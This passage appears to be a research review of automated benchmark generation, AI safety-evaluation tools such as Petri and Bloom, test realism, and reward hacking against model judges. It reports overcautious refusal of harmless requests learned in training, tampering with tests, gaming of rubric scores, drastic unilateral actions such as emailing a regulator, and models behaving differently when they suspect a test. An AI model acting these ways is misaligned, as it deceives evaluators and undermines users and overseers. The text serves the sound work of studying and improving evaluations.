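AutoBencher searches for whole topics instead of wrong answers. GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, proposes five topics within a subject such as history and writes 50 questions about each. A second model answers them. The program puts its accuracy on each topic into the next prompt and asks for topics on which models will do badly. After eight rounds, it tests all the models on all the topics and chooses the topic with the highest value of

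J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model. Separation is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those the program predicts from their results on existing benchmarks. Multiplying separation by 10 gives the three parts similar scales. If four models score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on a topic, difficulty is .30 and separation is .10. With a novelty of .40, J is .30 + 10(.10) + .40 = 1.70.

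Li and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing the earlier results. The table shows the percentage of questions the best model got wrong.

| Subject | Human-written questions | AutoBencher without feedback | Full AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3 | 25.7 | 44.0 |
| Economics | 5.6 | 20.6 | 32.1 |
| Science | 40.0 | 14.4 | 47.5 |

The comparison between the last two columns is good evidence that the feedback itself made the questions harder. Li and colleagues report improvements in every domain, but their results include exceptions. The best model missed only 11.3% of AutoBencher's multilingual questions, compared with 60.6% of the human-written ones. The generated maths questions also separated the models less well.

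### Wrong keys and obscure facts

A wrong answer key makes a question look very hard, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose a fifth of the keys in the four-model example are wrong and no model's answers match them. Every score falls by a fifth, so the best accuracy drops from 70% to 56% and difficulty rises from .30 to .44, but separation shrinks from .10 to .08. Because J gives separation ten times the weight of difficulty, it drops by .06. The final choice of topic therefore has some protection against errors that affect all models alike, but the search that produces the topics has none, since it uses only one model's accuracy. If GPT-4 writes bad keys about medieval coinage, that topic will look promising, and the next round may produce more topics like it.

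AutoBencher's main defence is to give the question writer information that the tested models don't have. For history, economics and science, GPT-4 writes each question and answer from Wikipedia articles. For maths, it writes a program that calculates the answer. This also lets GPT-4 set questions that it couldn't answer unaided. Crowd workers who checked a sample found errors in 5% of the items overall, with higher rates in history (6.7%) and science (7.2%).

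These error rates are low enough for some purposes. In history, wrong answer keys could explain at most about 7 of the 34 points by which the generated questions were harder than the human-written ones. In science, the generated questions were 7.5 points harder, so wrong keys could explain nearly all of the difference, unless the human-written questions had as many wrong keys. Wrong keys will also matter more as models improve. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they could account for half of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 90%.

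Obscure facts also make items harder, even when the answer keys are correct. A model could fail a history test because it doesn't know how many horses a minor duke owned. AutoBencher therefore accepts a topic in subjects like history only if its Wikipedia article has had more than 500,000 views. For maths, the researchers removed unimportant topics by hand.

The rule applies to topics, so individual questions can still be trivia. The article on the Late Permian extinction, the most severe extinction known, has 1.6 million views, but one question about it asks how far below normal the carbon isotope ratio of buried organic matter is, which few of those readers would remember. Crowd workers rated AutoBencher's questions about as important as those in MMLU, a standard set of academic questions, so most were probably more sensible than this one. A developer could apply a similar importance rating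 to each question before counting it as hard.

### Rankings that nobody expected

Novelty is an odd thing to maximise in a test. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on human-written economics questions, but sixteenth on AutoBencher's questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. A much smaller model, OpenChat-3.5, rose from eighth to second. Gemini's drop may reflect a real gap in its knowledge, which its developers would want to know about.

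AutoBencher's novelty metric rewards questions that rank models differently from existing benchmarks, but psychologists usually treat agreement with other measures of the same construct as evidence of validity, as Cronbach and Meehl did with their imagined anxiety test. A set of questions would also score highly on novelty if it depended on something other than economics, or if its ranking was mostly luck. A second test of Fordism, written by someone else, would help to show whether the gap is real or has one of these other causes. Even if it is real, a benchmark made up of the topics that upset the usual ranking would be a poor measure of economics as a whole.

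Separation doesn't rule out luck either. If every model had a 50% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of 7 points, and separation would be about .055. AutoBencher's reported separations in history, economics and science were between .026 and .042, all lower than chance alone would produce in this example. Luck has less effect when the models tend to fail on the same questions, so these differences may still be real. AutoBencher also writes a larger set of questions for the winning topic, and recalculating J on that set would show whether the topic had won by chance. But it would not show whether models that are better at economics score higher, as discrimination requires.

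AutoBencher can also search for harmful requests that models fail to refuse. Models answered 38% of the requests it found, compared with 28% of those in an established safety benchmark. A harmless request in this set is an error like a wrong answer key, because a model that sensibly answers it is scored as unsafe. Human reviewers agreed that 98.4% of the requests were harmful, so such errors can account for very little of the 38%.

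### Tests that a model can recognise

Some safety problems appear only in longer interactions, for example when a model working as an agent finds evidence of fraud or learns that its operators plan to replace it. Anthropic's Petri generates such situations automatically from a researcher's short description of the scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model plays the user and invents the results of any tools the tested model uses, and a judge model then scores the transcript for misbehaviour.

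*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool to Petri that measures how often a particular behaviour occurs. It works out what the behaviour involves, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores the results. Petri's current version, 3.0, can be combined with Bloom, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations*.

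Capable models often notice that such a scenario is artificial, and they may behave better as a result. Developers therefore revise or filter the scenarios for realism, which they measure in three main ways:

- Remarks. A judge model searches the transcript, including any visible reasoning, for statements by the tested model that it is in a test.
- Ratings. A judge model reads the finished transcript and rates how real it seems.
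- Realism win rate. A judge model compares the transcript with one from real use and picks the more realistic. The win rate is how often it picks the test, so 50% would mean that it can't tell them apart.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to reduce remarks in which the tested model voices suspicion that it is being tested. The developers rewrote seed instructions by hand and added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for rewriting if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of these remarks by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall as well, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

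### Why silence is weak evidence

A model can suspect that a scenario is a test without saying so. If a model suspects 60 of 100 scenarios and comments on half of those, a developer who discards the 30 with comments is left with 70 scenarios and no remarks. The model still suspects 30 of the 70, or 43%. If chance determines which suspected scenarios it comments on, running the same 70 again would produce about 15 new remarks. The filter has removed some unrealistic scenarios, but the absence of remarks is mostly a result of selection.

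Rewriting a scenario may also remove whatever prompted the comment without removing the suspicion. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured both remarks and win rates while revising Petri's scenarios. In one experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, the average score for remarks fell from .19 to less than .01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The realism win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, meaning that another copy of Opus 4.7, shown a test next to a real transcript, still identified the test 89% of the time.

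This doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 was suspicious during the tests, because telling two transcripts apart on request is easier than noticing something wrong in the middle of a task. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the model's remarks as a lower bound on its awareness, and its ability to pick out the test as closer to an upper bound. In this experiment the two bounds are so far apart that the near absence of remarks is only weak evidence that the model was unaware.

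The measures can also diverge in the other direction. The same researchers built DISH, which runs the tested model inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, with that program's usual instructions and tools. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21%, but remarks stayed roughly the same.

### What realism can remove

Some of the features that make a scenario look like a test are there on purpose. An auditor may give a model secret information and contradictory orders because the researcher wants to see what it does with them. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to keep these features and remove only avoidable ones, such as inconsistent tool results. Several models still took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the revisions. The developers read the transcripts and found that this was likely because the temptations now came later and among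 more routine material, and some models missed them. Without reading the transcripts, a developer might have concluded that the models were safer.

Ahlqvist and colleagues optimised much harder. Before the auditor sends each message, a copy of the tested model criticises the draft, the auditor revises it, and another copy picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of this process, and the winners competed in a knockout tournament. The table shows the results for 149 scenarios.

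| Model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The same model helps revise the messages, chooses among them and judges the final win rate, so the win rate isn't a held-out check. This circularity matters less here because the tests need to convince the model being tested, which makes its judgment the relevant one.

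The more serious problem was that the scenarios drifted from their purpose. A judge model's score for how well they followed their seed instructions fell for every model tested. It fell most for GPT-5.5, from .88 to .73 in the smaller set of 50 scenarios used to measure this. GPT-5.5's own criticisms were responsible. Only about 9% of them took the scenario's goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Win rates also rose in the scenarios that kept to their purpose, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

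GPT-5.5's lower misbehaviour score is therefore hard to interpret. In the original scenarios, much of its misbehaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody else to turn to. The realistic versions never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. It may well behave acceptably in ordinary offices, but the revised test no longer measures what it does when all three conditions hold. In the realistic versions, the two Claude models were more likely to go along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, a problem the blunter original scenarios had largely failed to reveal.

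Selecting for a higher win rate can also favour harmless scenarios over dangerous ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare pairs of real transcripts, and it tended to judge the harmful requests to be fake. A perfect imitation of a dangerous request would therefore score well below 50% against ordinary coding sessions. Developers can reduce this bias by comparing each scenario with similar real conversations, if they can find enough.

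### Checks against people and real use

Human checks of these tools cover misbehaviour and remarks better than realism. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 Bloom transcripts by hand and found a rank correlation of .86 between their scores for misbehaviour and those of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 judge models. They also instructed models to show ten peculiar behaviours, such as flattery, and Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model showed the behaviour just as much. This test resembles Cronbach and Meehl's comparison of groups that should differ in anxiety, but it was an easy version because the models and Bloom were given the same descriptions of the behaviours.

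Bloom's judge also rates how unrealistic each transcript is, and a researcher can discard the least realistic ones. In a test of whether Sonnet 4.5 favours itself when judging, discarding transcripts that looked unrealistic, invalid or recognisably artificial slightly raised the measured rate of bias. The hand labels covered only misbehaviour, so they don't show whether people would have discarded the same transcripts. Ahlqvist and colleagues checked their judge of remarks against 65 transcripts they had annotated themselves, but had no human ratings to check the win rates or the scores for following the seed instructions.

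Comparisons with real use are more informative, though still limited. When Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tools and code, the average win rate in such comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8% across a set of coding scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still tampered with the tests its code had to pass about as often as before. Perhaps signs that it was being tested had never affected its behaviour in this task, or perhaps a scenario has to be far more convincing before its behaviour changes. The experiment could also have missed a modest change, since it had only 50 transcripts per condition.

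To control for the strangeness of the task, Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulated sessions with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions. Even with the better of the two improvements, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the simulation more than 80% of the time, so an ordinary request wasn't enough to make the rest of the session convincing.

Other researchers avoid most simulation by replaying real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which a new model continues conversations that users had with an earlier one, after identifying details are removed. The new model showed signs of test awareness about as often as in real use. But dangerous situations are rare in ordinary conversations, so a developer who wants to study them may have to accept a less realistic test.

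## Experiments that compare the metric with human ratings before and after optimisation

To find out whether optimisation makes a metric a worse measure of quality, researchers need people to rate the output before and after optimisation. The blind review of CPIG's creativity problems came close to this design, but the reviewers rated complexity and difficulty while the metric scored originality. In two other experiments, people rated much the same quality that the metric was meant to measure, but the optimised texts were college essays and lesson plans, so the results apply to test items only by analogy.

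A rise in the metric is hard to interpret on its own. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had a language model review 984 research papers and revise them over ten rounds in response to its own reviews. The overall score rose for 36% of the papers, which could mean that they improved or that they came to suit the reviewing model better. Before revision, the scores from the six models they tested correlated at most .39 with the closest human score, though human reviewers' scores correlated only .26 with one another.

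### Twenty-three college essays

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, marked each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall mark and suggested improvements. A second copy, the author, then rewrote the essay. The researchers ran this process for five rounds with GPT-3.5 and five with GPT-4, both now very old models.

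The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, who used the same marking guide. Three of them marked each version of each essay. No rater saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't reward a version just for being a revision.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar marks on average. Over the rounds of rewriting, the judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar. For the other qualities, the human marks stopped improving after the first rewrite or later declined.

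One of the essays is about a student whose choral-speaking team hardly turned up for practice. The table shows the GPT-3.5 judge's marks.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Detail | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The original ends with a joke, in which the student casually mentions that the team later came in the top three. The judge's feedback was that the reflection should be deeper, so the author model added two sentences about trust, inspiration and "an environment of motivation and collaboration" after the joke. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The addition follows the feedback, but it spoils the ending and could have come from almost any essay about leadership. The third rewrite is identical to the second, but its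 mark for detail is two points lower, so some of the variation in the marks is noise.

### When the writer and judge share a history

Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of the model mark each version without seeing the earlier drafts or comments. For the essays GPT-3.5 wrote, these marks stayed close to the human ones. The judge in the loop was the same model with the same marking guide, so seeing the earlier drafts and comments must have caused much of the inflation in its marks.

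The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw either one round or three, the judge's marks were clearly higher than the human ones, and the gap was larger with three. When one saw three rounds and the other only one, the gap was not statistically significant.

They suggest that an author and judge based on the same model make the same misjudgements, and that a shared history makes this worse. The first part doesn't fit well with the separate copy, which had the same preferences but didn't inflate its marks. Perhaps a judge that has asked for more reflection tends to give higher marks when it sees more. But then a judge that saw three rounds should have inflated its marks whatever the author saw.

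With 23 essays in each setting, the experiment may also have been too small to separate these explanations. If the gap between the judge's and the human marks varied across essays with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error for the average gap would be about 0.65 points. A moderate gap could easily have gone undetected in the settings where the histories differed.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4. The GPT-4 judge gave higher marks than people did in the middle rounds, but the human marks were rising again by the end. A different team, Pan, Jones and colleagues, concluded in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that larger models do not solve the problem, but they were studying a side effect. When a model rewrote tweets to get more engagement, the tweets became more toxic. A stronger model could get better at its task and still cause harm that nobody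 asked it to avoid.

More recent evidence on separating the writer from the reviewer is mixed. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then asked the same model to look for them.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were planted ones |
|---|---|---|
| New session, sees only the finished work | 27.1% | 31.5% |
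| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Reviewing in a new session worked better than a second review in the original session, but not reliably better than a first review there. Song had earlier claimed that it was, but withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified. Starting a new session takes almost no effort, so it is still a sensible precaution. But every method missed more than 70% of the errors, so a developer who wants to catch wrong answer keys will need a better one.

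### What better judges fix

Researchers now call it "reward hacking" when a score rises without a matching improvement in quality. Studies from 2026 have tested whether better judges prevent it. Most used other judge models or known answers instead of human raters, so they can show when a judge's scores stop tracking a better check, but they are weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. On ordinary answers, agreement with the large judge was 87.8 for a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning and 85.9 for a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, where 100 is perfect. Based on these figures, a developer would probably choose the 14-billion-parameter judge.

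The researchers then used the judges to train other models. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from the large judge fell. Using bigger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges, scores from the large judge rose too. But when the researchers read the highest-scoring model's answers, they found it had learned to refuse harmless requests and present the refusal as the correct response. The same model also beat a much stronger one about 90% of the time on a public writing benchmark that used a different judge.

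Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to which judge was safe to optimise against. The researchers couldn't use the large judge to settle the question either, because the same trick worked on it. They settled it by reading the answers, and the pattern was obvious in more than 100 that they checked by hand.

Planting a known bias in a judge can show which features a model exploits first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They kept the score without the bonus as a reference. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the reference score stalled or fell.

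The model began exploiting a feature sooner when that feature had accompanied good answers more often early in training. In one set of tasks, it began exploiting certain words, which were slightly more common in good answers, at around step 116, and self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, at about step 478. The order was the same in the other set of tasks. There were only six runs, but the result makes sense because training for good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. If good test items usually have long explanations, a judge's bias towards long explanations may be one of the first weaknesses that refinement exploits.

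Saying that an answer is correct can also raise its score. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched a trained model's answers for statements that they were correct or met the criteria. When a judge regraded those answers with instructions not to give credit for such statements alone, the mean score fell from .83 to .42. The second grading was stricter in general, so the statements may not account for the whole difference. Still, a developer could remove sentences such as "this is the only defensible option" from an item's explanation before a judge sees it.

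### When every criterion is right

A judge can apply each criterion correctly and still reward worse answers, as in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. Even after training with a strong judge, the trained model's answers won on 85.8% of the questions when judges used the criteria, but the original model's answers won on 78.4% when the same judges didn't use them. The weighting of the criteria may explain this. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, while less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

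The way the criteria are added up also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model trained on a weighted sum of criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria written by physicians. A judge model, not the physicians, scored the answers against both sets. Given only the information that a baby had a fever, the medical model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

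Length alone did not explain the fall, since shortening the answers by 42% did not change the score. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss without changing their wording. An answer then earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's credit for certain serious faults, reached 36.8, much better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's score.

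The same problem could arise with test items. Suppose a judge scores a question on ten equally weighted checks. A well-presented question with a wrong answer key scores 9 out of 10, while a correct but slightly clumsy one might score 7. A loop that selects by total score will keep the question with the wrong key. CLAIM's rule that the weakest area limits the overall score is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the judge detects that the key is wrong.

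### Answering before judging

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on school mathematics using the model's own verdicts on its answers. The model had to answer in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of answers judged acceptable rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

Adding more judges did not help much. After training, judges from three different companies unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. A judge told to work out the answer for itself while looking at the proposed one still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a smaller sample. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. The proposed answer was visible in both cases, so the order of the steps made the difference.

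Zhou also shows how large the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth can get. Let A be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

gap = (1 − A)f − Am

The gap can't exceed 1 − A, because f is at most 1. The same limit applies to answer keys. If 95% of a generator's keys are right, a judge's pass rate for keys can be at most 5 percentage points too high, however convincing the wrong keys become. If only 70% are right, it can be up to 30 points too high. This error can therefore be much larger in a loop that writes questions at the limit of the model's knowledge than in one that writes easy vocabulary questions.

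The same failure occurred without any training, in a procedure much closer to filtering test items. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and also judged them. Programs picked at random passed hidden tests 27% of the time, and programs picked using the judge's approval passed just 29% of the time. The judge's approval rate rose from about 47% for the random picks to 88% for the selected programs.

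Having the judge answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. This step made the smallest judge slightly worse at assessing programs, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that can be compared exactly. A judge can easily answer a multiple-choice question before seeing the key, and a mismatch would be a good reason to send the item to a human editor. For a fill-in item, the judge's answer might reveal a word missing from the key, but it can't show that the key is complete.

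### A tutor that repeats itself

The second experiment with human ratings used a metric based on theories of learning. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) wanted to measure how well an AI tutor adapts its teaching to the student. They gave the tutor a short description of a learner and asked for a sequence of five activities. For each activity, the tutor made five choices, such as how much support to give, with four options for each choice, and wrote a sentence or so to explain each one.

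Their index is the average of 25 scores, one for each choice, ranging from −1 to +1 according to how well the choice suits the learner. The explanations don't affect the index. Like other averages of separate scores, it is highest when the best choice appears every time.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planned lessons for 2,000 imaginary learners. The researchers took the 30 plans with the lowest index, and eight of those with the highest as controls. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on examples containing the highest-scoring choices and used it to write new plans for the 30 learners. Thirty-one graduate students with education degrees rated the plans from 1 to 5 before and after the 30 were replaced, several weeks apart, without knowing which had changed.

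| | Index before | Index after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 plans replaced by the tuned model's | 0.05 | 0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans | 0.59 | 0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The unchanged plans kept their high ratings, so the raters had not simply become harsher. In every tuned plan, each of the five choices stayed the same across all five activities. For instance, a learner who started with close guidance would still get it in the fifth activity, however much they had learned. The researchers describe the index as encoding "a learner who does not learn".

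The index also failed as a measure of adaptation, because it rose even though the model stopped adapting one of the five choices it was supposed to adapt. On 200 new learners, the tuned model's average index was 0.42, against 0.30 for the same model before tuning. But the tuned model assigned all 200 the same kind of thinking task, repeated practice, whatever they already knew. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, and gains on the other four choices hid the loss.

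### How much of the fall came from the index

The drop of 1.43 points is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to tell how much of it came from optimising the index, because the tuned plans differed from the originals in other ways.

The most important change was in the explanations. The training examples used a fixed bank of 100 generic phrases, and the tuned model copied 748 of its 750 explanations from them word for word. The original explanations had referred to the learner's situation, but the tuned model's hardly ever did. The index gave no credit for generic explanations, so any harm they caused came from how the researchers wrote the training examples.

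The raters' comments suggest that repetition mattered. Two people classified the comments on each plan's weakest aspect. They found complaints about repetition in 19% and 25% of the comments on tuned plans, compared with at most 3% for the original plans. Ratings that came with this complaint averaged 2.2. The other ratings of tuned plans averaged 3.2, still more than a point below the original 4.46. Repetition therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although some raters may have disliked it without naming it, since they were asked for only one weakness.

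A different model also wrote the new plans. Before tuning, Qwen's plans for the same 30 learners had nearly the same index and variety as Gemini's, and their explanations referred to the learner about as often. This makes it less likely that the change of model caused the fall, but no educator rated those plans. A follow-up study could settle both questions by having educators rate the untuned Qwen plans and tuned choices that have explanations written for each learner.

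The researchers also tried a gentler form of tuning that corrected only one of the five choices in each training example. It kept the plans varied but raised the index by at most about a third as much as the full version. Educators didn't rate these plans either, so the experiment shows what happens when a model is tuned to the index's maximum, but not whether gentler tuning would have helped.

### Valid for measuring, valid for optimising

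Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity". They argue that researchers validate a metric on existing kinds of output, while optimisation produces outputs that nobody has examined. A metric could therefore measure existing lesson plans accurately and still give an absurd plan the highest score.

The general point is sound, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, because the researchers never established that the index was a valid measure. On the original plans, the index correlated −.15 with the educators' ratings, which is indistinguishable from zero. The educators rated the 30 plans with the lowest index as highly as the eight with the highest. The researchers argue for the index's validity from its origins in learning theory and its ability to tell plans apart, which leaves out most of what Cronbach and Meehl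 count as evidence.

The low correlation doesn't prove that the index was invalid either. About 90% of the original ratings were a 4 or a 5, and the raters didn't agree at all on which plans were better. Even a perfect index couldn't correlate strongly with differences that were mostly noise. The researchers recommend including deliberately bad plans in future studies, so that raters have clear differences to detect and the index can be tested against them.

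Another, more specific reason to doubt the index is that three of its eleven scoring tables depend on how far the learner has progressed towards competence. When the researchers asked Gemini and Qwen to identify the learner's stage from the descriptions, both did little better than guessing, as did a simple program trained on the text. The descriptions apparently didn't contain this information, so the educators presumably couldn't find it either, and part of the index scored the tutor on something that neither the tutor nor the raters knew.

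The experiment therefore shows that optimising a plausible metric can do harm, and that the harm doesn't show in the metric. It doesn't show a metric that at first agreed with experts and then stopped. The essay experiment is closer to that, since the judge and the human raters started with similar average marks. But similar averages don't mean that they agreed on which essays were better, and 23 essays from an obsolete model are weak evidence. The clearest case is the pair of judges that agreed almost equally well with a larger judge on ordinary answers but had opposite effects in training, though that study used a model as its standard instead of people.

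### What carries over to test items

The most useful lesson from the tutoring experiment is to work out what output would get a perfect score before starting an optimisation loop. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz suggest that anyone who publishes a benchmark should also publish its highest-scoring output. Test developers can work out the highest-scoring output for their own metric on paper, without testing any pupils. If it would be ten copies of one question, or a scenario that gives everyone an original idea, the metric needs changing.

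Developers should also be careful about when they stop refining, because the score inside the loop is a poor guide to the right moment. In the essay experiment, most of the improvement people could see came in the first rewrite. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports that the share of runs that raised the visible score without improving results on hidden tasks rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as agents went from 10 to 100 steps of improving programs. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a weak judge, the judge's score was highest at or near the end of training, but quality on an outside medical benchmark had peaked much earlier and then lost a quarter of its gain.

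A second judge that doesn't influence the loop can also help a developer decide when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another family. A test developer could do the same with a sample of items from every round, and stop to read them if the gap between the two judges' scores widens.

It may also be better to leave good items alone. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends refining only answers that fall below a usable standard, which also limits how much a refinement loop can change answers that were already good. In the study, subject experts rated original and refined answers for datasets used to evaluate AI systems. Answers refined in response to a critique were the most likely to be judged to need no further work, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

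The sizes of these effects don't carry over to short test questions. An essay has room for many extra adjectives, but a multiple-choice question has little, and someone can check its answer key. Fine-tuning a model on the best-scoring choices also optimises for the metric much more strongly than showing the model a few good items in a prompt. Short questions might therefore deteriorate more slowly than essays or lesson plans, though nobody has measured this.

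Essays are written for readers, so a reader's opinion of an essay is close to what matters. A test item, however, has to separate pupils who understand from those who don't, and in the Polish trial more than half of the generated items that experts rated highly had statistical problems. Refinement could make questions too easy without changing their expert ratings, or improve them in ways that experts don't notice. To repeat the essay experiment with test items, a researcher would have to mix questions from the first and last rounds in one test, give it to a few hundred pupils, and have experts rate the questions blind.
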